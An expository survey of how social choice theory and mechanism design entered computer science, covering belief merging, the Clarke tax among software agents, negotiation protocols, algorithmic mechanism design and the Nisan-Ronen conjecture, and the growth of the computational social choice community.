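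In 2005, Maria Silvia Pini, Francesca Rossi, Kristen Brent Venable and Toby Walsh studied the same escape for voters who find some options incomparable. If the collective result may also leave options incomparable, a rule can satisfy unanimity and independence without a dictator by ranking a above b only when everyone does, although this gives everyone a veto. But they proved that there has to be a dictator again if the result must always have a single best or a single worst option, so leaving options incomparable is of little use to a group that has to choose one.

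Doyle and Wellman listed the possible compromises without picking one condition to give up. They ended by recommending a priority list that people revise whenever an important new conflict appears, which amounts to having a dictator in Arrow's sense, but one that people can replace.

Doyle's *Rational Belief Revision* (1991) extended the result to choosing which beliefs to abandon when new information contradicts them. The leading theory, by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, assumed a complete ranking of beliefs by how reluctant the reasoner is to give them up. Doyle objected that reasoners in practice have only partial criteria, such as how recent a belief is or how authoritative its source, and that combining these runs into the same impossibility. A fixed ranking also gives strange results, since a program that must give up either its most valuable belief or a thousand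 others, each almost as valuable, will discard the thousand.

### Whether independence suits criteria

Of Arrow's conditions, independence had the weakest defence when the voters were people. Doyle and Wellman give two arguments for it when the voters are criteria. The first is that a program should not change its conclusions when it learns something that rules out only inferior states. Doyle gives an example of the erratic behaviour that can otherwise follow, in which a program believes x, y and z. If it is told to give up "x and y", it keeps y, but if it is told to give up "x and y, or z", it keeps x instead, although z has no bearing on the choice between x and y.

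This is a good reason to want consistency, but a program can be consistent without satisfying independence. It could compute Borda scores once, over every state its language can describe, and keep the resulting order. New information would then remove states from that order without rearranging the rest.

The drawback is that the scores depend on how the designer divides up the possibilities. Suppose one criterion ranks three states a, c, b and two others rank them b, a, c. Then a and b tie with 4 points each. If the designer splits c into two versions that differ trivially, a leads by 7 points to 6. Independence rules this out, which is probably the best argument for requiring it in a program, since a program's alternatives depend partly on its vocabulary.

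The second argument for independence is that an aggregation rule without it rewards misreporting. Criteria have no interests of their own, so misreporting is a concern only when people with interests supply them, as when rival experts each contribute to one system.

Criteria also differ from people in that some are numerical. A program can weigh sample size against recency and check which weights predict best. Doyle and Wellman accepted that numerical weights would remove the impossibility. They doubted that designers would want to assign a number to every state, though they thought programs might learn useful numbers from experience.

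### Merging contradictory sources

Belief merging combines several databases, or several people's beliefs or goals, into one consistent whole when no source takes precedence. From 1998, Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez developed postulates for it, which they set out in their survey *Logic Based Merging* (2011). The result must respect any fixed constraints, such as physical laws, and must be consistent if the constraints are. If the sources do not conflict with each other or with the constraints, merging puts their beliefs together. Rewording a belief must not change the result, and merging two sources must not favour either one. If two groups of sources, merged separately, have some outcomes in common, merging all the sources together must give exactly those outcomes. This last postulate is close to the consistency condition that Young and Levenglick used to single out Kemeny's rule.

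The postulates allow different ideas of fairness. A majority operator lets any group of sources prevail if it is repeated often enough, while an arbitration operator is meant to give a result that is not too far from any source. No operation could satisfy an early version of the postulates together with the condition first proposed for arbitration, and *On the semantics of merging* argues that two of the postulates were at fault.

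Konieczny and Pino Pérez illustrate the difference with four owners of a block of flats, who may build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building two or more raises the rent. Owners 1 and 2 want all three and don't mind the rent. Owner 3 wants nothing built and no increase. Owner 4 wants the tennis court and the car park without an increase, which is impossible. The distance from an outcome to an owner is the smallest number of yes-or-no facts (three facilities and the rent) that would have to change to satisfy that owner. These are the distances for six of the permitted outcomes:

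| Outcome | Owners 1 and 2, each | Owner 3 | Owner 4 | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, rent rises | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Tennis court and car park, rent rises | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Tennis court only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Car park only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Pool only | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3 |

Building everything gives the smallest sum but ignores owner 3. Comparing the options by their worst-off owner, and breaking ties by the next worst-off, leaves a choice between the tennis court and the car park.

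Both methods avoid Arrow's theorem by using a common scale. They build the scale by counting facts, which treats the pool and the rent as equally important to everyone, though no owner has said so. Summed distance is the same as Kemeny's rule when the facts are comparisons such as "Peter is above Paul" and the constraint requires a consistent ranking.

A source that cares about the outcome may lie. In *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2011) describe three friends who choose a holiday by finding the options with the smallest total distance from their stated wishes. Marie would accept a short trip to the mountains, staying at home, or a long holiday with both sea and mountains. If everyone is honest, the short mountain trip and staying at home tie with a long holiday at the seaside only, which she does not want. If she conceals that she would accept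 the long holiday with both, the seaside holiday moves one step further from her stated wishes and drops out of the tie.

Summed distance is safe from such lies if the source that might lie accepts only one outcome. Merging that puts the worst-off source first is open to manipulation in almost every case, because it favors results close to every source, and a small change in one report can move the result. The safest method ignores degrees of distance and counts only how many sources accept each outcome. This is essentially approval voting, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like. It escapes the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem because each source divides outcomes only into acceptable and unacceptable, and the result may be a tie. But Everaere and colleagues found that this method is also open to manipulation if a source cares how close an unacceptable result comes to its wishes.

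Philosophers and legal scholars had found a similar problem in court decisions. Judgement aggregation studies groups that vote on logically connected questions. Suppose three judges must decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable, which requires both. The first judge says yes to everything. The second accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third only that the defendant broke it. Majorities then find that the contract was valid and that the defendant broke it, but also that the defendant is not liable. Merging by summed distance avoids this contradiction, but here the judges' three opinions tie, so the court still has no verdict.

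Belief merging and judgement aggregation differ mainly in their inputs. *Belief Merging versus Judgment Aggregation* explains that judgement aggregation takes opinions on a chosen list of questions, while merging takes each source's beliefs as a whole. Strategic behaviour is a problem in both, and Dietrich and List (2007) proved a counterpart of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem for judgements in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*.

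Beliefs, unlike goals, can be true or false, so a merging method can also be judged on accuracy, which Arrow's conditions leave out. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if independent voters are each more likely than not to be right on a yes-or-no question, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Konieczny and Pino Pérez report an extension of the theorem to several options and unsure voters, for which approval voting is the right method. When sources are evidence about a fact, accuracy seems a better standard than fairness between the sources.

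### Search engines, ratings and clusters

Around 2000, computer scientists began to apply the axiomatic method to other objects. Cynthia Dwork, Ravi Kumar, Moni Naor and D. Sivakumar (2001) treated search engines as voters and web pages as candidates, partly to fight spam. Computing a ranking by Kemeny's rule is NP-hard even with four voters, so they proposed a fast repair that can be applied after any method of combining rankings. It swaps neighbouring pages whenever most engines rank the lower one higher. If most engines rank every good page above every spam page, the repaired ranking does too.

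David Pennock, Eric Horvitz and Lee Giles (2000) studied collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from other people's ratings. They required unanimity, independence, and predictions that don't depend on how generously each person uses the rating scale. Under these conditions, the prediction has to follow the preferences of one other user, a dictator in Arrow's sense. This is less worrying than in politics because people can ignore a recommendation, but it wastes the information in everyone else's ratings.

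Jon Kleinberg (2002) proved an impossibility theorem for clustering, the task of dividing points into groups according to the distances between them. He showed that no clustering method can meet three conditions at once, though any two are compatible: changing the unit of distance does not change the groups, every division is possible for some set of distances, and moving points closer within groups and further apart between them leaves the groups unchanged. The third condition is open to doubt, because pulling the points of one group into two tight clumps may be a good reason to split it. The theorem involves no voters, so it uses Arrow's method but not his result.

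Alon Altman and Moshe Tennenholtz (2005) used the method to justify a rule instead. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search engine, ranks a page highly if highly ranked pages link to it, so the pages are both the voters and the candidates. Altman and Tennenholtz showed that five axioms single out the order that a simplified PageRank produces. Under one axiom, a page may pass its votes through a committee of intermediate pages without affecting how the other pages rank.

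## Voting and the Clarke tax among software agents

Around 1990, computer scientists in distributed AI, which studies how several programs can work together, also began to design votes for programs that act for people with competing interests. Much of the field's early work assumed that one designer had built the whole system and could make every program cooperate. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, describe the harder case, in which the programs have different owners. For example, computers at the telephone companies AT&T and MCI might share the load of message traffic, but each would work for its own company. Researchers call such programs agents, and a system of them a multiagent system. Nobody can dictate how all the agents behave, but someone can set the rules for how they interact.

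The standard way for agents to settle on a joint plan was negotiation, often a long exchange of offers and counter-offers. Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991), in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, argued that negotiation mainly serves to reveal each agent's preferences, after which the best plan can be calculated. They proposed that the agents vote instead, but they saw two drawbacks in ordinary voting rules. An agent can gain by misreporting its preferences, as Gibbard and Satterthwaite had proved, and a ranking doesn't show how much each plan matters to the agent. They addressed both with a tax that the economist Edward Clarke had devised in 1971 for decisions about public goods.

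### How the tax works

Suppose three agents must choose between plans A and B. Plan A is worth 10 to agent 1's owner and nothing to the other two owners. Plan B is worth 6 to agent 2's owner, 3 to agent 3's and nothing to agent 1's.

The agents could submit sealed bids, with the higher total winning and the supporters of the winning plan paying what they bid. But then agent 1 has a reason to bid less than 10. A bid of 9.10 would still win and would save 0.90. If agent 1 guesses wrongly and bids 8.50, the group ends up with B, although A is worth more in total. Clarke's method removes the temptation by making the payment independent of the agent's own bid:

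1. Each agent declares a value for every plan.
2. The plan with the highest total wins. Here A wins by 10 to 9.
3. The organiser recalculates the result without each agent in turn. Without agent 1, B would have won and the other two would have gained 9. Without agent 2 or agent 3, A would still have won.
4. Each agent pays the loss that its presence causes the others. Agent 1 pays 9, and the other two pay nothing.

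Agent 1's owner is left with a net gain of 1. False declarations by agent 1 or agent 2 don't improve on honesty:

| Declaration | Total for A | Total for B | Winner | That agent's tax | Its owner's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, honest (10) | 10 | 9 | A | 9 | 1 |
| Agent 1 exaggerates (20) | 20 | 9 | A | 9 | 1 |
| Agent 1 understates (8) | 8 | 9 | B | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2, honest (6) | 10 | 9 | A | 0 | 0 |
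| Agent 2 exaggerates (8) | 10 | 11 | B | 7 | −1 |

The economist Hal Varian's *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents* (1995) gives a general proof that an agent does best by declaring its true value. The agent's net gain is its true value for the winning plan, plus the total the others declare for that plan, minus the best total the others could have had without the agent, which it cannot influence. The organiser picks the plan that maximises the agent's declared value plus the others' total. If the agent declares its true value, that plan also maximises its net gain, which is what its owner wants, so no lie can do better, whatever the others declare.

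The Clarke tax doesn't contradict the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which covers rules that must accept every possible ranking of the outcomes. Here an outcome is a plan and a set of payments, and the method assumes that every owner would rather pay less and values money the same whichever plan wins. Money also provides the common scale that Arrow's framework lacks, but it is a questionable scale for fairness because an owner who can afford to pay more has more influence on the result.

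### Finding plans and values to vote on

Economists usually take the options and people's values for them as given, but a program has to compute both. Ephrati and Rosenschein show how much the method of computing them matters, using an example in which three agents want the same blocks arranged differently. Agent 1 would need two moves to reach its own goal, agent 2 three and agent 3 four, and each agent values its goal at that number of moves.

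If the agents treat anything short of their complete goal as worthless, agent 3's arrangement wins and agent 3 pays 3. If they give credit for partial success, the same arrangement wins but the tax falls to 1.5. A third method takes the goal's value and subtracts the moves still needed to reach it. The winning arrangement is then one move away from each agent's goal, and nobody pays tax. The Clarke tax gives agents a reason to report their values honestly, but their designers still have to choose how the agents calculate those values.

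To produce the options, a central program collects every agent's goal and searches for the largest sets of conditions that can hold together. Each agent's complete goal appears in at least one of these sets. Ephrati and Rosenschein kept this search separate from the vote because agents could gain by lying about their goals if the program calculated the best compromise directly. In the blocks example, agent 1 could add conditions to its goal that happen to hold in its favourite arrangement, which would make that arrangement look like the best compromise.

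The agents also have to carry out the plan, and the tax works only if each agent's share of the work is fixed in advance. If the agents that benefit most were given more work, which would seem fair, an agent could reduce its share by declaring a false goal.

### Waste, privacy and collusion

The tax has to leave the group, because agents who shared it could gain by overstating their preferences. Suppose agents 2 and 3, who lost the vote on plans A and B, split agent 1's payment of 9 as compensation. Agent 2 could then declare 6.90 instead of 6. Plan A would still win, by 10 to 9.90, and agent 2's compensation would rise from 4.50 to 4.95.

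The group can lose more from the wasted tax than from choosing the wrong plan. Plan A is worth 10, but the tax leaves the group a net gain of only 1, whereas plan B without a tax would have given it 9. Ephrati and Rosenschein point out that the total tax generally falls as the number of agents grows, because each agent is less likely to change the result. This helps little when there are only a few agents with strong, opposed interests.

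Their solution was to divide the agents into separate voting groups and have each group pay its taxes to agents outside it. Agents whose goals involve the same objects would vote together. The payments could be promises of future work, so the agents would not need a common currency. But outsiders may be hard to find. In an example with six agents, grouping them by shared objects gives three groups. If agents whose actions might interfere with each other's schedules must also vote together, all six belong to one group and nobody is left to receive the tax. An agent might also keep joining new groups to avoid paying its debts, a problem the two researchers left open.

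Clarke's method also reveals every agent's values to whoever counts the votes. Ephrati and Rosenschein's *Reaching Agreement through Partial Revelation of Preferences* (1992) describes how agents can keep some of their preferences secret and still reach the best choice for the group. An open auction shows why this is possible. The price rises until one bidder remains, and nobody learns how much more the winner would have paid.

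*Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* (1993) removes the central vote counter, which could fail or become a bottleneck. Distributing the count also means that fewer agents need to know how any one agent voted. The paper also considers how to modify the tax to give some agents more influence than others, which an organiser might want if money alone gives the wrong weights to agents' preferences.

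They also turned planning into a series of votes. In *Multi-agent planning as search for a consensus that maximizes social welfare* (1994), first presented at a workshop in 1992, the agents vote on the next joint action rather than on complete plans. They then vote again from the resulting state, until the plan reaches the state with the greatest total value. Nobody has to list the possible final states beforehand, and the agents do not have to reveal all their preferences. With a small change, the procedure also resists untruthful agents. A 1993 conference paper, *Multi-Agent Planning as a Dynamic Search for Social Consensus*, continued this work.

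Ephrati and Rosenschein (1996) brought the results together in *Deriving consensus in multiagent systems*. They say that mechanisms like the Clarke tax cannot be manipulated, leave no agent worse off for taking part, and maximise the agents' total utility. The last claim holds only if the tax is left out of the total, as the example with plans A and B shows.

The claim about manipulation holds only for agents that act alone. Suppose agents 2 and 3 both prefer plan B and agree to declare 11 each for it. B wins by 22 to 10, although A is worth more in total. Neither agent pays anything, because B would still have won by 11 to 10 if either one had been absent. The 1991 paper listed such coalitions as an unsolved problem. Software makes the problem worse, because one owner could enter two agents under different names and have each declare 11.

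### Negotiation without a tax

Rosenschein was also working with Gilad Zlotkin on negotiation, the method that the Clarke tax was meant to replace. They wanted negotiation rules under which agents would do best by being honest, without any money leaving the group. Their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994) collected much of this work.

One of their examples involves two postmen who can exchange letters before they set out. Each would have to walk 8 units to deliver its own letters, but one could deliver everything on a single round of 8. If both are honest, they toss a coin for the round, and each walks 4 units on average. If the first postman hides a letter for a nearby house, its declared letters need a walk of only 6, so it can refuse any deal that makes it walk 8. The other postman then has to take all the declared letters, and the first walks 2 units to deliver the hidden one.

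Zlotkin and Rosenschein's remedy was to let the agents bargain over the odds of the coin toss. Whoever loses the toss delivers all the declared letters, and the agents choose the odds that maximise the product of their expected savings. If the first postman does the round with probability p, its apparent saving is 6 − 8p and the other's is 8p. The product of these savings is largest when p is 3/8. The liar then walks 8 units with probability 3/8 and 2 units with probability 5/8, an average of 4.25, which is slightly more than if it had been honest.

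They proved that under such all-or-nothing deals no agent can gain by lying if the tasks are "concave", meaning that an extra task adds no more to the cost of a large set of tasks than to the cost of a smaller set contained in it. Sending faxes is concave if the only cost is making the connection. Delivering letters is not always concave, and a postman can sometimes gain by claiming to have an extra letter, which he can quickly write if the deal requires handing it over.

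Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe the money wasted by the Clarke tax as the price of stability and note that their own method avoids it. But the theorem about lies applies to agents dividing separate tasks among themselves, which is easier than choosing between plans when one owner's success is another's failure. The Clarke tax can handle that kind of conflict, which is a benefit to weigh against the wasted money.

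### Whether software suits the theory better than people do

Critics had long told economists that game theory assumes people are far more rational than they are. Varian suggested that this assumption might suit software agents, which calculate much better than people, and that they might be the theory's most exciting practical application.

Varian also saw a danger that human bargainers mostly avoid. A program that buys things for its owner needs the owner's maximum price, and a seller who discovers it can charge exactly that. Likewise, if a selling program accepts any offer above a secret minimum, a buyer can start from zero and raise the offer in small steps until the program accepts. Varian compares this with an Australian sale of television licences in 1993. A company called Ucom won a licence with a bid of A$212 million, then defaulted. It had also made the next-highest bid, and after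 several more defaults it got the licence for A$117 million.

Varian thought that secrecy matters much less when a mechanism rewards honesty, because a truthful bid can't hurt the bidder. This holds for a single sale whose organiser follows the rules. But he also noted that records of past behaviour can be used to estimate what someone will pay, and truthful bids would be excellent records for this purpose. Ephrati and Rosenschein's work on privacy is therefore useful even when honesty is the best strategy.

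Conitzer and Sandholm, by contrast, expected strategic voting to become more of a problem among software agents, because a program is easy to copy and follows its strategy rationally, without emotion or confusion.

The two views are compatible. Programs that reliably pursue their owners' interests should report honestly when honesty serves those interests and exploit any loophole when it does not. Under the Clarke tax, honesty is the best strategy for an agent acting alone, but agents that collude can gain by lying, and copies of the same program could follow the same plan for cheating without having to trust each other. A rational agent can also be wrong about its owner's values, in which case even its honest reports can lead to a bad plan.

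### What later research kept

Rosenschein says on the Hebrew University website that his group was the first to bring mechanism design into AI, in 1989, and the first to bring in the Clarke tax, in 1991. Mechanism design is the design of rules that lead to good outcomes when participants act in their own interest. The general approach seems to have lasted better than the particular repairs. The university's records list 124 citations for *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, against 17 for the paper on distributed consensus mechanisms and 6 for the workshop paper on planning by successive votes.

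Researchers kept working on the practical difficulties that the repairs addressed. In *Practical voting rules with partial information*, Kalech, Kraus and colleagues (2010) looked for ways to find a winner without asking agents for all their preferences, because communication is limited and agents may want to keep information private. In the worst case, agents must still give all their preferences. *Computational Mechanism Design* treats the conflict between good incentives, limited computing power and limited communication as the central problem of a field of its own. Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen had already developed much of that field's theory, starting from payments like Clarke's.

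## Algorithmic mechanism design

Nisan and Ronen named the field in 1999 and gave it a way to measure success. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001), the full version of their paper, extends the problem of computers with different owners to the scale of the Internet. Each participant privately knows part of the input to a problem. A mechanism consists of an algorithm that chooses an outcome based on the participants' reports and a formula for payments. The field studies how good an outcome a mechanism can guarantee when everyone reports whatever serves them best.

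Algorithmic mechanism design overlaps with computational social choice, which uses the tools of computer science to study voting and related problems. Researchers in algorithmic mechanism design usually allow payments and express values as numbers in a common currency. They judge a mechanism by its approximation ratio, which compares its result with the best possible one in the worst case. If the aim is to minimize a quantity, a ratio of 2 means that the result is never more than twice the minimum. Social choice theorists usually start from rankings, without payments, and ask which axioms a rule satisfies.

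Nisan and Ronen credited researchers in distributed AI with bringing mechanism design into computing before them, citing Ephrati and Rosenschein's paper on the Clarke tax among others. They also took the word "agent" from these researchers, though they used it "in a much more restricted and well-defined sense". In *The Gödel Prize 2012* (2012), the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science credits Nisan and Ronen's paper and two others with laying the foundation for the rapid growth of algorithmic game theory.

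The Clarke tax belongs to a family of payment schemes called Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, or VCG, which achieve the best possible total value. These schemes are enough to solve some computing problems, such as routing a message across a network whose links have different owners. Suppose the cheapest route uses two links, which cost their owners 3 and 2, and the cheapest route that avoids them costs 9. VCG pays each owner the cost of the best route without their link, minus the cost of the rest of the chosen route. The first owner gets 9 − 2 = 7 and the second gets 9 − 3 = 6. Neither can gain by lying about their cost, but the sender pays 13 for a route that costs the owners 5.

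### Paying machines to report their speeds

In Nisan and Ronen's main problem, an organiser has to divide a list of tasks among n machines with different owners and wants the last task to finish as early as possible, an aim that VCG does not serve. Only the owner knows how long a machine needs for each task, and every minute of work is a cost to the owner. Without payment, all the owners would claim that their machines were slow.

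Their first mechanism, MinWork, gives each task to the machine with the shortest reported time and pays its owner an amount equal to the second-shortest. As with the Clarke tax, honesty is the best strategy because the winner's report does not affect the payment.

The resulting schedule can be poor. Suppose there are three machines and three tasks, and the first machine needs 59 minutes for any task while the others need 60. MinWork gives all three tasks to the first machine, which finishes after 177 minutes, whereas giving each machine one task would take only 60. With n machines and n tasks, MinWork's schedule can take arbitrarily close to n times as long as the best one. It cannot take more than n times as long, because MinWork never takes longer than the sum of the tasks' shortest times, and n machines need at least one nth of that sum even if they share the work perfectly.

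Nisan and Ronen also proved that no strategy-proof mechanism without random choices can guarantee a ratio below 2. Take two machines and four tasks that each need one hour on either machine, and suppose the mechanism gives two tasks to each. Now suppose the first machine instead needs almost no time for its own two tasks and slightly more than an hour for each of the other two. The payments offered to its owner depend only on the other owner's report, which has not changed. The time it needs for the original pair has fallen by nearly two hours, while the time for any other set has fallen by less or risen. The original pair is therefore still the most profitable set for the owner, and the mechanism has to assign it, since the owner could otherwise get it by lying. The second machine still works for two hours, although the first could take over one of its tasks and all the work would be finished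 in just over one. Other ways of dividing the four tasks lead to the same bound.

### The Nisan-Ronen conjecture

That left a wide gap between 2 and n. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no mechanism could improve on MinWork's guarantee of n. Over two decades, other researchers raised the lower bound to 2.41, 2.61, 2.75 and 3, and then to about the square root of n. In *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) proved that the limit is n.

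They draw each machine as a point and each task as a line between the only two machines that can do it in a reasonable time. Their proof shows that any mechanism with a finite ratio has a bad case shaped like a star, in which a central machine shares one task with each of the other n − 1 machines. Each outer machine could do its task in time z, but the mechanism gives all these tasks to the central machine, which takes about (n − 1)z to do them. A further task of length z that only the central machine can do brings its total to about nz, while the best schedule finishes in time z.

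The proof sets no limit on computing power, so the whole loss comes from having to make honesty pay. A comparison of the known ratios shows how large that loss is:

| What the organiser has to work with | Best guaranteed ratio | Proved lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| True running times, unlimited computing | 1 | 1 |
| True running times, polynomial time | 2 | 1.5, unless NP-complete problems have fast methods |
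| Owners' reports, no random choices | n | n |
| Owners' reports, random choices allowed | (n + 5)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |

In November 2026, two teams proved the limit in the last row with help from OpenAI's models: Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling*, and Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*. The limit holds even if honesty only has to be best on average over the mechanism's random choices. Nisan and Ronen had originally found that randomisation lowers the ratio for two machines from 2 to 7/4. Researchers had hoped that with many machines it might keep the ratio below some constant, but it only halves the loss.

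These are worst-case results, and MinWork may do much better in practice. Yiannis Giannakopoulos and Maria Kyropoulou showed that if running times are random and meet certain independence and symmetry conditions, MinWork's ratio grows no faster than log n divided by log log n. An organiser with extra information can also do better. *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (2026) describes mechanisms that use predictions of the running times. One of them keeps the ratio below a constant when the predictions are accurate, and at most proportional to n when they are wrong.

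Nisan and Ronen themselves considered an organiser who can time the machines at work and pay afterwards. Such an organiser can reach the best possible schedule by refunding each owner's actual working time and adding a bonus that is larger the earlier everything finishes. In their example, two machines have to do three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10 | 30 | 45 |
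| Machine 2 | 100 | 60 | 100 |

The best schedule gives task 2 to machine 2 and the rest to machine 1, and it finishes at time 60. Machine 1's owner would get a smaller bonus by lying to avoid task 3 or to win task 2. Claiming that task 3 takes 200 would move the finish to 100, and claiming that task 2 takes only 4 would give machine 1 all three tasks and move the finish to 85.

### Why approximation can undo honesty

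The bonus makes every owner want what the organiser wants, so an owner has no reason to mislead an organiser who always finds the best schedule. But finding the best schedule is NP-hard, and Nisan and Ronen proved that the bonus scheme is no longer strategy-proof if the organiser instead uses a fast algorithm that only comes close. If honest reports lead the algorithm to a mediocre schedule, an owner may be able to earn a larger bonus with a false report that happens to lead it to a better one.

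VCG payments have the same weakness. Suppose an auctioneer is selling two items, a and b. Bidder 1 values the pair at 10 and has no use for one item alone. Bidder 2 wants only a and bidder 3 only b, and each would pay 9. Finding the best combination of bids is NP-hard when there are many items, so the auctioneer takes a shortcut and accepts the highest bid, then the next highest that the remaining items can satisfy, and so on. With two items, this always achieves at least half the maximum total value.

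If everyone is honest, the shortcut gives both items to bidder 1, for a total value of 10 instead of the possible 18. The Clarke tax charges bidder 1 the loss to the others, which is 18, so bidder 1 ends up 8 worse off. If bidder 1 had bid 8 instead, they would have lost the auction and paid nothing. Exact optimisation would have given the items to the other two bidders, and bidder 1 would have had no reason to lie.

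Researchers have therefore had to design algorithms and payments together. One of Nisan and Ronen's solutions applies when the number of machines is fixed, the running times lie within known limits and the organiser can time the work. The organiser rounds all the times up to multiples of some unit and finds an optimal schedule for the rounded times, which takes polynomial time. Honesty remains a best strategy because the algorithm solves the rounded problem exactly, and with a small enough unit the schedule comes as close to the true optimum as the organiser likes.

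### Mechanism design without money

Payments are sometimes impractical on the Internet, are unacceptable in political decisions, and are illegal in many countries for organ donation. In *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money*, Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz (2009) proposed getting people to report their preferences honestly by accepting a somewhat worse outcome instead of using payments, and measuring how much worse it is. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem leaves little hope of doing this for arbitrary preferences, so they studied problems with more structure, beginning with choosing a location on a line.

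Suppose three people live 0, 2 and 10 kilometres along a road, and the town asks for their addresses to decide where to build a library. If the town builds at the mean of the reported addresses, honest answers put the library at 4. The person at 10 can move it to their own address by claiming to live at 28, because the mean of 0, 2 and 28 is 10.

The median is 2, and nobody can bring the library closer to home by lying about where they live. The person at 10 can move it only by claiming to live below 2, and the person at 0 only by claiming to live above 2. Either lie would put the library further from the person who told it. The median also minimises the total distance, which is 10 kilometres here, against 12 for the mean, so this aim can be met without giving anyone a reason to lie.

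Requiring strategy-proofness does lead to a worse location if the town wants to help whoever lives furthest away. The best location is the midpoint between the two outermost people, at 5, which leaves nobody more than 5 kilometres from the library. But the person at 10 can move the midpoint to 10 by claiming to live at 20. The median is still strategy-proof, but it leaves that person 8 kilometres away. Always building at the leftmost address is also strategy-proof, and its ratio is never worse than 2, because nobody lives further from the library than the distance between the outermost people, and even the best location leaves one of them at least half that distance away.

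Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that no strategy-proof rule without random choices has a ratio below 2. Suppose one did, and two people live at 0 and 1. Say the rule puts the library at a point p in the right half of the interval or beyond it. If the second person lived at p instead, the rule would have to put the library strictly between 0 and p to achieve a ratio below 2. But the second person could claim to live at 1 and get the library at p, where they live, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

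A lottery reduces the ratio to 1.5, the lowest any strategy-proof lottery can achieve. It picks the leftmost and rightmost addresses with probability 1/4 each and the midpoint with probability 1/2. In the example, the greatest distance then averages 7.5 kilometres. If the person at 10 claims to live at 20, the midpoint moves 5 kilometres closer to them, but the rightmost address moves 10 kilometres away. The second change is twice as large but half as likely, so lying doesn't reduce their average distance.

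With money, the town could build at the midpoint and still get honest answers if it charged each person for how far their report moves the library. The person at 10 moves it from 1 to 5 and would pay for 4 kilometres. Claiming to live at 20 would save 5 kilometres of travel but add 5 kilometres to the charge, so the person would gain nothing. The ratios of 2 and 1.5 therefore measure how much worse the outcome can be without payments. In other problems the gap can be much larger. *Anchoring for Truthfulness* (2026) considers a town that builds two libraries and wants a small total distance. It reports that the ratio of every strategy-proof rule without random choices grows at least in proportion to the number of people, while a rule that uses a lottery can keep the ratio to 4.

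### Two overlapping communities

Procaccia and Tennenholtz expected computer scientists, who were used to approximation, to find the absence of money new in their paper. They expected economists to find the approximation new, because economists had long studied matching and voting without money but mostly judged outcomes by yes-or-no properties such as Pareto efficiency.

A ratio can distinguish a rule that narrowly misses the ideal from one that misses it badly, even if both violate the same axiom. But someone first has to choose the quantity to optimise, and in the library example, minimising the total distance gives a different answer from minimising the greatest distance. Using either measure assumes that a kilometre is equally inconvenient for everyone, which is the kind of comparison between people that Arrow refused to make.

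The two fields share many researchers. Nisan also worked on how often a random false ballot succeeds, and Procaccia on how large a coalition must be to change an election. Tennenholtz, whom Nisan and Ronen thank for comments on their drafts, helped find the axioms behind PageRank. Researchers in both fields publish at the same conferences on artificial intelligence, multiagent systems, and economics and computation.

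Even so, the 2016 handbook of computational social choice leaves out mechanism design with money, apart from a few concepts used in its chapters on manipulation and matching. It also excludes approximate mechanism design without money, although Procaccia was one of its five editors. It does cover fair division and coalition formation, which economists do not always count as social choice. Brandt and the other editors attribute this to "sociological reasons", meaning the way the research community had developed.

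## The computational social choice community and its new questions

According to Brandt and colleagues, the term "computational social choice" was first used for a specific research area in the announcement of a workshop held in Amsterdam in December 2006. Computer scientists had been publishing on voting for seventeen years by then, and researchers working on separate problems were starting to notice how much these had in common.

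Eighty people attended the workshop that Endriss describes in *The 1st international workshop on computational social choice*. They included logicians, economists, philosophers and psychologists as well as computer scientists, and the programme had room for 38 of the 48 submitted papers. Noam Nisan gave an introduction to algorithmic mechanism design, and the political scientist Steven Brams spoke about dividing a cake fairly.

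The community, which calls itself COMSOC, set out two directions for the field in *What is Computational Social Choice?* (2006). One applies computer science to social choice, for example by analysing the complexity of voting rules. The other applies social choice to computing, for example by using economists' measures of social welfare to judge how a network shares its resources. Game theorists already had places to meet computer scientists, but social choice theorists did not.

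The workshop became a biennial series. In 2010, 44 researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. *Computational Foundations of Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2010) notes that only half of them were computer scientists. The *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016) has 36 authors, and its editors wrote that the community had grown in two decades from "a handful of enthusiasts" to hundreds of researchers.

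The community's interests have changed since then. Lang (2022) says in *From AI to Computational Social Choice* that researchers have more or less abandoned the early idea of software agents that vote for people. More of them now start from practical problems, such as how residents should vote on a city's budget. By 2026 the COMSOC website also listed machine learning among the field's subjects, along with the questions of whether a program can learn a good voting rule from data and whether axioms can improve learning algorithms that affect groups of people.

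### How much welfare a ranking can hide

In *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) evaluated voting rules by how much welfare a group can lose because its members submit rankings instead of utilities, not by whether the rules satisfy axioms. They had in mind software agents, which usually assign an exact utility to every candidate. Later work is mainly about people, who find it easier to rank options than to put numbers on them, as Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) explain in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*.

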